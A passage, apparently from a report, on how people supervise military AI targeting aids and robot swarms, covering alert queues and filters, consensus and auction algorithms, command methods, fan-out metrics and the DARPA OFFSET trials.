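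After the Vincennes case, Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into showing altitude on the large Aegis screens, and Crowe suggested adding a label such as "ascending" or "descending" so that nobody would have to compare two numbers during a fight. But a screen that showed everything that might matter would be as hard to read as the original data. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that even panels that explain an AI's conclusions add complexity, which can weaken the operator's control. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that the best image-recognition models are worthless in a broken workflow. Maven's team placed engineers beside users to study how the users worked.

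Automatic cueing points the analyst to part of an image, as Maven's yellow boxes do. Earth Imaging Journal describes a Navy-funded program that detects and tracks vehicles and people in drone video. A cue shortens the search, but it may also draw attention away from whatever is outside the box, such as a nearby child. The journal also reports that soldiers were more willing to use a software assistant called RoboLeader when they could quickly check whether it was right, though this doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes. Checks still have to be quick, because a cue that takes 30 seconds to verify saves no time.

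Extra staff help only if they relieve the bottleneck. On the morning of the Uruzgan strike, the analysts' commander in Florida doubled every position. More people watched the video, but their findings still had to go through one chat link and one pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that before a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed civilians, the support teams could likewise add context only through a secure chat. The inquiry into that strike recommended better information sharing and a procedure to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief.

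Ranking does little harm as long as the analyst can keep up. An important alert that the software wrongly treats as routine takes six and a half minutes instead of six. If more than 120 alerts arrive an hour, however, the routine queue never clears and the alerts at the bottom never reach a person. The ranking then filters out alerts, even if nobody decided to discard any.

Adaptive interfaces change what they display according to the situation or signs of strain in the operator. During a gunfight, the software might hold back routine messages. But on the Vincennes, Rogers thought the gunboats were the most immediate threat and kept his display on them, so an interface that followed his priorities would have shown him even less of the airliner. A safer design might interrupt him only when a spoken report contradicted the recorded data, but the software would have to interpret the report and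 identify the contradiction correctly.

### Summaries and AI agents

A language model can condense hundreds of reports into a page. If each sentence links to its source, a reader can catch a false statement by following the link, but an omission is much harder to catch because it has no link. A summary could also change the wording in small ways that matter, such as turning "possible rifle" into "rifle". People make the same mistakes. The ground commander in Uruzgan got a human summary that left out the screener's most important message.

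AI agents go further by searching for information and proposing what to do about it. The Department of War announced such a system on 25 June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. People will keep authority over targeting decisions. Testing and operational evaluation were still to come, so the announcement shows what the department wants from the system but not how well it works. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options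 ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concern about the power of such agents and how to govern them.

Faster analysis can move the queue to the commander. A commander who needs 10 minutes to judge an option can handle six an hour. If agents produce five an hour, each option takes an hour on average from arrival to decision. If they produce seven, the backlog keeps growing, and the commander can then refuse some options unread or spend less time on each.

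In March 2026, retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in *How the military is using AI in war* that the US military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. If a proper review of each target took half an hour, reviewing 1,000 would take 500 hours of work a day. That would require 63 people on eight-hour shifts with no slack, and the queue model suggests that a staff without slack would fall far behind. Whether a hurried approval still counts as a decision depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

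### What nobody sees

Software filters determine which alerts people never see. A designer may have chosen the filter's rules months earlier, without knowing the mission, and the officer on duty may not know that anyone made that choice. But people can miss more without a filter. Suppose 200 alerts arrive in an hour and 10 of them are important. An analyst who can read only 120, picked at random, will find six of the important ones on average. If a filter discards half the alerts but keeps nine of the important ones, the analyst can read everything that remains and could find all nine.

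An analyst who reads at random has a 60% chance of seeing any particular alert, whatever it is about, but a filter may discard the same kind every time. If it always drops faint signs of children near a vehicle, even a careful analyst will never see them. This is a serious danger in targeting, because designers usually build filters to find weapons and vehicles, whereas the evidence that should stop a strike may be a playground, a fence or brightly coloured clothing. The Uruzgan helicopters stopped firing when a crew spotted such clothing.

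Staff can check a filter by reading a random sample of what it discards. In the example, reading 10 discarded alerts an hour would raise the analyst's load from 100 alerts an hour to 110 and the average delay from three minutes to six. The sample would include a wrongly discarded important alert about once every 10 hours, so measuring the filter's error rate would take weeks. People away from the front line could do this work without slowing the analyst if the software keeps what it rejects. Investigators could find out what the Uruzgan crew had withheld because they had the crew's conversations and chat messages. They would have much less evidence if a filter kept no record of what it discarded.

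Software could also check for reasons not to strike. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Several targeting experts hope that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps can flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might have caught the outdated record of the school in Minab. But its warnings would add to the alerts people already have to review, and would help only if someone had time to read them before the strike.

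## How do swarms coordinate, and how do people direct them?

If a person had to steer every robot in a swarm, decisions would pile up in a queue like the analyst's. If each of 20 drones needed a decision every minute and each decision took five seconds, the operator would have 100 seconds of work every minute. Engineers therefore leave most of the coordination to software, and the operator directs the group. How much the operator can achieve depends on how the robots divide the work and what they do when messages don't arrive.

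### Four ways to organise a swarm

Suppose a group of drones is searching farmland for a lost soldier. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four structures that could organise the search.

Under central control, every drone sends its findings to one planner, which gives each drone its own task. The planner has all the available information, so it can find a good plan quickly, and an operator can look at the plan before the drones carry it out. But central control takes a lot of radio capacity, and if the planner breaks down or the enemy jams its link, the drones get no new orders. Scharre adds that detailed plans can fail on a fast-changing battlefield even when the radios work.

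In a hierarchy, a top-level controller directs several squad controllers, each of which directs a few drones. Less data has to travel to the top, and a squad can keep searching if it loses contact with the rest. But if a squad controller is lost, its drones have no direction until another takes over.

Drones that coordinate by consensus have no leader. They vote or hold auctions, exchanging short messages with their neighbours until they settle on a plan. This works over poor radio links, and the group can survive the loss of any one drone. But agreement takes several rounds of messages, and if the network splits, each part may settle on a different plan.

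In emergent coordination, the drones have no agreed plan. Each one reacts to the drones around it, as birds in a flock do, or to traces that others have left, as termites do when they build. Jamming can't disrupt a swarm whose members only watch one another. But nobody can predict exactly where a given drone will fly, and without a shared record of the search, the drones could miss a field without anyone knowing.

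Most practical designs will probably combine methods. Scharre suggests that robots could keep their spacing through simple reactions while a central program moves the squads and people make the larger decisions. UNIDIR distinguishes how orders reach the robots from how the robots then coordinate. For example, an operator might broadcast one order to the whole group, and the robots might then hold an auction to divide up the work. The operator would have complete authority over the order but no direct say in which robot did what.

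### Agreeing on a number

Robots often have to agree on a number, such as a heading or a meeting point. Suppose three ground robots, A, B and C, have to choose a meeting point along a road, and they initially propose points 10, 20 and 60 m from a gate. B can exchange radio messages with both of the others, but A and C are out of each other's range.

In consensus averaging, each robot repeatedly moves its estimate toward its neighbours'. If xᵢ is robot i's estimate and ε is the step size, the rule is:

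new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × Σ(xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over each neighbour j

With a step size of 0.3, the first exchange gives:

A: 10 + 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 13

B: 20 + 0.3 × [(10 − 20) + (60 − 20)] = 29

C: 60 + 0.3 × (20 − 60) = 48

The mean is still 30, because each link raises one robot's estimate by as much as it lowers the other's. The link between A and B, for example, raised A's estimate by 3 and lowered B's by 3. A second exchange gives 17.8, 29.9 and 42.3, and after ten exchanges all three estimates are within 1 m of 30. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) shows that a connected network of any size reaches the mean in this way, without any robot needing to know how many others there are.

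The shape of the network greatly affects how quickly the swarm reaches agreement. If A and C could also talk to each other, the first exchange would give 28, 29 and 33, which is already close to agreement. In large networks, according to Olfati-Saber and colleagues, randomly replacing some short links with longer ones can raise the usual measure of convergence speed by several orders of magnitude.

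A larger step size can also help, but only up to a point. At 0.8, the robots in the line overreact to one another. B's estimate goes from 20 to 44, then to about 10, then to 57, and the swings keep growing.

One robot that never changes its estimate can determine the whole group's final estimate. If C's software sticks at 60, A and B will both end up at 60, whatever they proposed. An operator can do this deliberately by fixing one robot's value so that the others follow it. If A sticks at 10 while C sticks at 60, B settles at 35 and the three never agree.

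The same rule can keep robots in formation. Each robot adds a fixed offset, such as "20 m to the left", to its neighbour's position, and the group settles into a shape instead of meeting at a point.

### Dividing up a search

Averaging is no use for deciding who searches where, because half a robot can't go to the wood and half to the field. One solution is an auction in which the robots are the bidders. Each robot scores every area by how well its sensors suit the ground and how soon it could get there, and the highest bid wins. Suppose three unlike robots make these bids, each for an area it would search first:

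| Robot | Wood | Field | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter with a heat camera | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Fast fixed-wing drone with an ordinary camera | 30 | 90 | 40 |
| Ground vehicle with a close-range camera | 75 | 10 | 40 |

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes how robots can divide up tasks by auction without a central auctioneer. In its consensus-based bundle algorithm, each robot builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that would raise its score most, given the tasks already on the list. Neighbouring robots then share the highest bid they have on record for each task and which robot made it. A robot that has been outbid on a task removes it from its list, along with every task it added later, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would do the lost task.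 It then bids on tasks to refill its list, and the process repeats until no list changes.

In the example, each robot can list up to two areas. The quadcopter bids 80 for the wood and then only 30 for the farm, because it would arrive there late. The ground vehicle bids 75 for the wood and then 25 for the farm. The fixed-wing drone bids 90 for the field, and its bids for a second area are too low to matter.

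When the bids circulate, the ground vehicle loses the wood and so drops the farm. But it can now go straight to the farm, so it bids 40 and beats the quadcopter's 30. The quadcopter gets the wood, the fixed-wing drone the field and the ground vehicle the farm, for a total of 210.

The total would be higher, at 225, if the ground vehicle took the wood and the quadcopter took the farm. The auction doesn't produce this plan because the quadcopter never has to give up an area where it is the highest bidder. Choi and colleagues accept such losses so that the robots can divide up tasks quickly and without a central computer. The total is still at least half of the best possible, as long as the robots' information is accurate and each extra task adds no more to a robot's score than it would have added earlier.

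Someone with this table could predict the result. Predicting it would be very hard with 30 robots whose bids change with wind and battery charge, but the software could still show why a robot won an area and what the next-best bid was.

### When a robot or a radio link fails

Suppose the fixed-wing drone crashes on its way to the field. The other robots still have its bid of 90 on record, so they leave the field alone. Engineers can prevent this by adding a time limit, so that an area is released if its winner sends nothing for, say, 30 seconds. The quadcopter could then add the field to its list.

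But the drone may be searching normally with a broken radio, and the quadcopter would then repeat its work. Shortening the time limit makes such duplication more common but reduces how long an area goes unsearched after a real crash.

A split in the network causes duplication on a larger scale. If the ground vehicle is cut off from the other two robots before the bidding starts, it will win every area it bids for, including the wood, which the quadcopter has also won on the other side of the split. When contact returns, the robots can compare bids and the ground vehicle can give up the wood, but by then it may have searched half of it. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends the bundle algorithm to robots that exchange messages without a common schedule. This makes the algorithm more suitable for real radios, but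 robots still cannot compare bids while they are cut off from each other.

The three robots choosing a meeting point have a similar problem. If C loses contact after the first exchange, when the estimates are 13, 29 and 48 m, A and B will meet at 21 m and C will wait at 48 m. A and B's original proposals averaged 15 m, but C influenced the first exchange. An operator in contact with A and B would receive a report that the robots had agreed, so the report should include how many robots took part.

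In a search, these faults mostly waste time and battery power. They would matter far more if the task passing between robots were a strike that an operator had approved.

### Robots that differ

If the three searchers had been identical, any of them could have replaced the fixed-wing drone. A heterogeneous swarm can lose an ability when it loses a single robot. At night, the quadcopter may be the only robot that can find a person under trees, and two spare ground vehicles could not replace it. Planners may want to hold such a robot in reserve, even if it wins the auction for a nearer area.

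Differences in speed and role also make timing harder. A fixed-wing drone that finds something has to circle until the slower ground vehicle arrives. A robot that carries water can't start fighting a fire until another robot has found the water. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly planning becomes difficult. With 15 subtasks and five robots, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, ways to assign each subtask to one robot, before considering the order of the work. A commercial solver needed more than 10 minutes for problems of this size.

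Robots from different makers or armies may also store information in incompatible formats. In a 2026 exercise on Salisbury Plain in England, British, American and Australian swarms shared data with one another, which the British Army's *Strength in swarms* calls the exercise's biggest achievement.

The operator of a mixed group has to remember what each robot can do and judge whether a delay means trouble or just a slow vehicle. Hussein and Abbass (2018) report in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* that people respond more slowly and make more errors when they keep switching between tasks. Software can hide some of the differences between robots, for instance by letting the operator ask for "a search of the wood" without naming a robot, but the operator will still need to know about them if the only suitable robot is out of action.

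### Ways of giving direction

An operator can steer one robot, the leader, and let the others follow. This suits a group that has to travel together. The operator can predict roughly where the group will go, though not each follower's path, and can change its course at any moment. But steering takes up nearly all of the operator's attention, and it is a poor way to divide up a search. If the leader is lost, the operator loses influence over the group unless the software appoints a new leader.

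Changing a swarm's parameters changes how the whole group moves. *Fluidic Body* (2026) describes small wheeled robots that move like a fluid as they follow a person's hand. The user can set the fluid's viscosity and density, which change how flexible the group is and how far it spreads out. In a physical demonstration, users complained most often about delay, but users of the same controller in virtual reality did not. The physical system's radio sent commands only every tenth of a second, and the robots had to turn before moving. A person using such controls can predict the general shape of the group but not the position of each robot.

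Limits on area and time are also parameters. They let an operator predict where the robots will not go and when they will stop, provided the robots know their own position. UNIDIR points out that limits can affect behaviour indirectly. Robots that would have spread evenly over a hillside may bunch up along a boundary.

An operator who wants a more specific manoeuvre can choose a play, which is a prepared group behaviour, instead of steering each robot. A search play might place drones in a row 50 m apart and send them across a field. Scharre mentions commands such as "disperse" and "encircle". Plays are probably the easiest method to predict, because engineers can test each one and operators can rehearse it. The operator can adjust a play or switch to another, but may have none that suits a situation nobody prepared for.

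Marking an area leaves more decisions to the robots. In the exercise on Salisbury Plain, drones flew to a location, divided the sector among themselves, scanned it and sent back images, according to a soldier quoted in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). The operator can redraw the area quickly and predict where the drones will look, but not necessarily which drone will reach a given spot first. Scharre also suggests marking places on a map as attractive or repellent, like the scent trails of ants. This directs robots less strictly than a boundary does, because a robot might cross a repellent area to reach something attractive enough on the other side.

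An operator can also state a goal in ordinary language, such as "search the farm first and keep away from the road". This allows the widest range of changes and requires the least training, but the result is the hardest to predict. Software has to turn "keep away" into a distance, and the operator may not learn that the distance was set to 20 m until a drone is beside the road. The program could show its plan and the distance before the drones take off, but the operator would then have more to check.

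More detailed control does not always give better results. Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment in which Kolling and colleagues had simulated robots search for and collect objects. Even simple autonomous swarms did better than swarms whose low-level actions people controlled. The people adapted better to unstructured surroundings, which is a good reason to let them change the plan while the software handles the spacing. An operator might mark the farm, choose a search play and steer a single drone only to look behind a barn.

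### Commands that come too early

After a command, a swarm needs time to settle before it is ready for the next one. If the operator intervenes too soon, the swarm can perform worse than if the operator had waited, which researchers call *neglect benevolence*. *Neglect tolerance* describes how a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it. A swarm can show both effects, so an operator can intervene too early or too late.

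The averaging rule shows how this can happen. Suppose three drones are flying north in a line, and each follower turns toward its neighbours' headings with a step size of 0.3. The operator turns the leader east, to 90°. After two exchanges, the middle drone is heading 38° and the last one only 8°.

If the operator now turns the leader south, to 180°, it will fly in almost the opposite direction from the last drone. The leader may leave radio range before the others have turned, and then they will never receive the new heading. If the operator had waited for 20 exchanges, both followers would have been within 10° of east, and the group would have been much more likely to make the second turn together.

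An impatient operator can easily make this worse by sending a second command, because the last drone barely reacts at first and may seem to have missed the first one. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of the field, suggests estimating whether a swarm is ready from how long ago the last intervention was, how accurate the swarm's direction is and how well it is holding together. A display could use these measures to show "still turning" or "ready".

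Waiting can also do harm. If the drones are heading for a storm, a disorderly turn now may be better than an orderly one 20 seconds later. Scharre argues that operators need training to know when to correct a swarm and when a correction would make the result worse. A display can help operators judge when a correction would make things worse, but it can't account for a storm unless someone has connected it to a weather report.

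### Language models and formal rules

Several studies from 2026 use language models to widen the range of commands an operator can give. *Auto-HSI* (2026) notes that existing experiments usually offer only a small, fixed set of behaviours. In its prototype, a user describes a new group behaviour in words and links it to a gesture, and a language model then writes the code that runs on each robot. This removes the main limitation of plays, but the new behaviours are less predictable than plays because nobody has rehearsed them.

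*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single instruction into a search by several drones. In 255 simulated missions, the drones found the incident they were looking for 95.7% of the time and missed it in 11 missions. The success rate alone doesn't show whether an operator would have noticed any of those 11 searches going wrong. A planned user study will measure planning time, workload and how well people detect errors.

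To reduce mistakes, some designs check the language model's output before robots act on it. In *CommandSwarm* (2026), a language model turns commands into behaviour trees, which are branching sets of conditions and actions, and a parser checks that each tree is valid. The parser can reject an action that doesn't exist, but not a valid tree that sends the robots to a different farm from the one the operator meant.

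Temporal logic allows a stricter check, because it can express rules about the order of events. For example, "no robot enters the building until someone has sealed the gas leak" becomes:

¬enter U sealed

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Chen and colleagues write the mission's goals and rules in this form, and software works out which task sequences the rules permit. A language model then proposes detailed steps within those limits, and a scheduler assigns them to robots. The check covers only the written rules and relies on correct information. If camera data wrongly indicates that the leak is sealed, a plan to enter the building will pass the check.

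Chen and colleagues tested the system in a simulated rescue at a chemical plant, with 40 robots of five kinds, including helicopters, legged robots and tracked vehicles. In one case, the plan for a gas fire called for a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes but failed to find the mesh, so the system switched to water, which the drone found within 35 seconds. In a separate comparison with harder missions, the system completed 96% of its tasks on average, compared with 76% for the best competing system. Systems in which a language model directly wrote every robot's actions scored below 26%.

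The study also reports 77% fewer operator interventions and 49% less physiological stress. Even so, the single operator made 140 inputs during the 11-minute mission, about one every five seconds. In most of them, the operator identified or confirmed things that the robots' cameras had found. The software had taken over much of the planning and left the operator with a job rather like that of the analyst who checks alerts.

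In *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the operator can add or cancel a task during a mission, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it. In a simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks. Wang and colleagues warn that replanning too often can send robots back and forth between tasks. An operator who keeps changing priorities could cause the same problem. This resembles neglect benevolence, where a swarm can perform better if the operator waits before intervening. DARPA's OFFSET exercise provides some evidence on how many robots one person can manage in this way.

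### Trials by armed forces and companies

Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory, has given the British Army a test swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft, and by September 2026 soldiers had spent eight weeks experimenting with it. Two industry teams built versions of the system, one led by the Saab company BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition. According to Forces News, a minister told Parliament that the first phase of the project ended in April 2026. The UK government announced that a single operator had controlled three air and land vehicles in an earlier Dstl trial.

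Dstl calls the eight-aircraft trial a success and says people command the swarm as a group. It gives no figures for how much ground the aircraft searched, how often they failed or how many commands they needed. The Army plans more trials in 2026 and 2027, mainly to learn what such swarms are good for before it buys any.

The Pentagon wants one interface for many kinds of vehicle. In January 2026 its technology-buying unit, DIU, launched a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a commander's spoken, written or touch-based instructions into tasks for a fleet (DIU, 2026). The competition offers up to $100 million, and companies that fail a round drop out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said troops should state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want in plain language instead of "clicking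 through menus or programming behaviors". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that ordinary troops are supposed to be able to use the software without special training.

Donovan also said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. This is hard for someone with no special training, especially when the vehicles differ, and it is harder to test than whether the vehicles follow commands. The evaluators run each entry in live tests and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and said it would publish results when the competition ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

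A test by Shield AI of the United States and Destinus of Europe resembled combat more closely. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes how the company's V-BAT drone scouted and relayed radio signals for several Destinus Hornets, which are faster strike and interceptor aircraft. An operator chose the targets, and the software coordinated the Hornets' timing so that they approached from several directions. When the V-BAT sent a new target location, a Hornet planned a new low-altitude route without anyone editing its path. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) places the flights in Oklahoma.

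The aircraft had different roles, so they depended on one another. If the enemy shot down the V-BAT, the Hornets could lose both their scout and their relay. Shield AI describes the operators as "on the loop", but by its own account the operator still decided whether to engage, which is closer to having a person in the loop.

In a later test in Spain, an operator designated a target and a Hornet dived onto it on the operator's command. Shield AI (2026) plans to move the software to Destinus's Ruta strike aircraft in Ukraine, where further tests will examine how reliably and consistently the system works.

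## How many robots can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. It depends on how often each robot needs attention and how long the operator then spends on it. In a simulated rescue at a chemical plant, the operator of 40 robots made an input about every five seconds, which left little time for any more robots.

### The fan-out formula

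Suppose each robot in a search can work alone for 300 seconds before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to correct it. The 300 seconds are the robot's neglect time, which *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) uses as a measure of autonomy. The 20 seconds are the interaction time.

After helping one robot, the operator has 300 seconds before it needs help again. That is enough time to help 15 others for 20 seconds each, which makes 16 robots in all:

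fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 300/20 + 1 = 16

A robot may also have to wait while the operator notices its call and works out what it was doing. If this takes 10 seconds, each visit uses up 30 seconds of the operator's time, and the fan-out falls to 11:

300/(20 + 10) + 1 = 11

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, similarly adds 5 seconds for the operator to grasp the situation. In pilot tests, taking manual control of a drone after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 33 seconds. Each drone needed some kind of attention every 263 seconds on average. If every visit took the combined 38 seconds, one person could handle about seven drones. The main study used fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

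The formula assumes that the robots ask for help one after another, without overlapping. With 16 robots and 20-second visits, the operator has no free time, so two calls at once disrupt the schedule. A version of the queue model used for the analyst's alerts gives an average wait for the operator of 54 seconds with 16 robots and 23 seconds with 11. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) add in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula ignores false alarms, which also take up the operator's time. Fan-out is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a sensible staffing level.

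### Why no single number holds

Better software can raise the fan-out for the same job. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it couldn't. A better interface can also help by shortening each interaction with a robot. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, consider autonomy and interface design together because both affect how much time the operator has left for other robots.

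The robot's task can matter even more. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed a robot that was learning four handling tasks with occasional help from a remote operator. In a task with a disk, the robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds, so one operator could in principle serve about 118 such robots. In a task with a test tube, it needed 42 seconds in 1,365, which reduces the number to about 32. The paper's own estimate covers only ten robots, and it warns that average load does not show how long robots would wait if several needed help at once.

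Searches with simulated robots have given much lower numbers. In Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, people assigned goals to robots in a search, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). The 2014 paper also reports other tasks in which the benefit did not level off. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), which describes a large swarm built by the arms company Northrop Grumman, cites earlier work that put the limit at 8 to 12 robots.

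Fan-out also depends on how well the robots must perform. Someone who doesn't mind a drone hovering idle for ten minutes can supervise more drones than someone who wants every drone searching all the time. A claim that one person can run 100 robots means little without a standard of performance.

The main way to supervise well over a dozen robots is to give one command to many of them. If a 20-second command sets 20 robots to work, the operator spends one second per robot, and the formula gives a fan-out of 301. Taranta and colleagues explain that when each robot needs its own commands, the operator's effort rises in proportion to the number of robots. It can rise faster if the operator has to coordinate them by hand, for example by switching between two robots that are pushing opposite corners of a box. With good planning software, it may hardly rise at all. But a shared command saves time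 only while it suits the whole group, and a robot that gets stuck in a doorway still needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention.

### One commander and 100 robots

The strongest evidence on very large groups of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its final exercise, in November 2021, two teams sent swarms through a mock town at Fort Campbell. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the people who commanded one of those swarms.

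Two commanders took turns wearing a virtual-reality headset and directing drones and ground robots, mostly by starting parts of a prepared mission plan or choosing plays. On the main days, a single commander had 81 to 93 real robots, and simulated ones could bring the total above 100. When the team deployed 140 real robots on the last day, both commanders worked at once.

Adams and colleagues measured workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, using sensors and self-ratings. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded speech and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

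Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts with data, but the longest continuous period lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The commanders completed their missions, and the paper's answer to its title question is an unqualified yes.

The number of robots doesn't explain well when overload occurred. On a day with important visitors, the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. After the visitors left, the share fell below 5%, even though the team had added 30 simulated robots. The longest spell of overload came on another day, when only 30 simulated robots were connected. The team was restarting a failing communications system, and the commander's commands weren't going through.

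One commander felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose robots for a task. On one shift, he had to launch only the simulated drones from a group that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing near the real drones. On another occasion, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," he said. A workload score doesn't measure how inaccurate a commander's picture of the swarm is.

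The study has other weaknesses. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so their results are weak evidence of how ordinary soldiers would perform. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so a model estimated visual workload, although the job relied heavily on sight. The noise meter failed for much of the exercise, and stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload. The software was also trained on data from people supervising a single aircraft. These problems could have made the overall scores too high or too low.

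The commanders' own ratings are inconclusive because ratings taken ten minutes apart can easily miss a short peak. They averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the sensor-based scores. On one difficult shift, a distraction prevented the only rating due during a peak. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams describes the results as a first step, not a final solution.

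### The people around the operator

Counting only one commander leaves out everyone who didn't send commands to the robots. In the team Adams and colleagues studied, other people changed batteries, watched for danger in the streets and passed on instructions about what the swarm should do next. Someone also had to walk through the launch area to revive drones that the simulated enemy had disabled.

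Northrop Grumman's team at the same exercise had one operator for 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Taranta and colleagues list the people involved:

| Role | People | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | 1 | Sets the aims and the plan, but sends the robots no commands |
| Swarm operator | 1 | Turns the plan into commands for groups of robots |
| Health engineer | 1 | Watches the network and fixes faults remotely |
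| Field operations officer | 1 | Runs launches, recovery and safety |
| Field support | 8–9 | Places, retrieves and repairs robots |
| Network engineer | 1 | Helps with the radio network |

This comes to 13 or 14 people, with about 13 robots per person. The team settled on its main roles over several exercises, and each role roughly matched what one person could handle without overload. The operator could direct 174 robots partly because a second person decided what the swarm should do and a third dealt with faults.

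Some of these jobs should shrink as the equipment improves. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field staff, and at the exercise they tried a trailer that launched, recovered and charged drones automatically, but it couldn't launch many at once. The commander's job is harder to automate because it consists of deciding what the swarm is for.

The 174 robots also had a fairly simple mission, mostly reconnaissance, because errors in position and sensing kept the ground robots from entering buildings reliably. When hardware failed or the software couldn't cope, the operator sometimes had no useful group command to give and robots stood idle, so the ratio of 174 to one includes robots that weren't always doing useful work.

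Adding a second operator doesn't necessarily halve the workload. When the two commanders in the other team divided the town between them, one said his workload fell, but the other felt that his rose because he had to warn his colleague about possible conflicts and work out which of them had caused what he saw near the boundary. The sensors recorded only the first commander, whose scores never reached overload on that shift.

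### When the swarm grows or shrinks

A swarm in combat would lose robots and receive replacements, so the number its operator supervises would keep changing. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect people. In two online studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to say what colour it was and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

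The first study, with 16 people, used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two from one clip to the next. After a small drop, people tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the number had stayed the same, so some of the earlier effort seemed to linger. After a small increase, they usually rated it the same or lower. Accuracy changed little in either case.

The second study, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16. People were worse at naming the missing drone's colour after the number rose by eight or more, and better after it fell by eight or more. The lingering workload disappeared. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people reset mentally. They advise adding robots gradually and, when an operator needs relief, removing enough at once for the operator to feel the difference.

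That advice is still tentative because the paper reports averages and error bars but no significance tests, and the participants only watched. Workload may also have seemed to linger simply because people based each rating on their previous one. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring in practice, which would leave the operator to assign tasks and handle unexpected problems.

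In *From One to Many* (Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues, 2024), 18 adults under 30 sat beside a small arena with 15 wheeled robots, of which between one and 15 were moving. The participants had to keep the moving robots inside the arena by pressing a single button that made all of them turn. Each trial lasted one, three or five minutes.

People found the task harder and more arousing as the number of moving robots rose, although results for neighbouring group sizes, such as 13 and 15, often didn't differ clearly. Longer trials also felt harder. With a single robot, time seemed to pass more slowly and people felt less absorbed than with most of the larger groups. This suggests that giving an operator as few robots as possible may not be ideal either.

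One press of the single button affected every moving robot, so giving a command took no more effort with 15 robots than with one. The task still felt harder with more robots, probably because people had to watch more of them near the edge. Group commands reduce the work of giving orders, but people still have to watch what the robots do next.

Kaduk and colleagues relied on what participants said after each trial. The researchers did not report how many robots escaped, so we can't tell from the study whether control got worse as the task felt harder. The trials were also far shorter than the three-hour shifts at Fort Campbell, and the robots moved at random instead of carrying out a plan.

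### Moving robots and judging strikes

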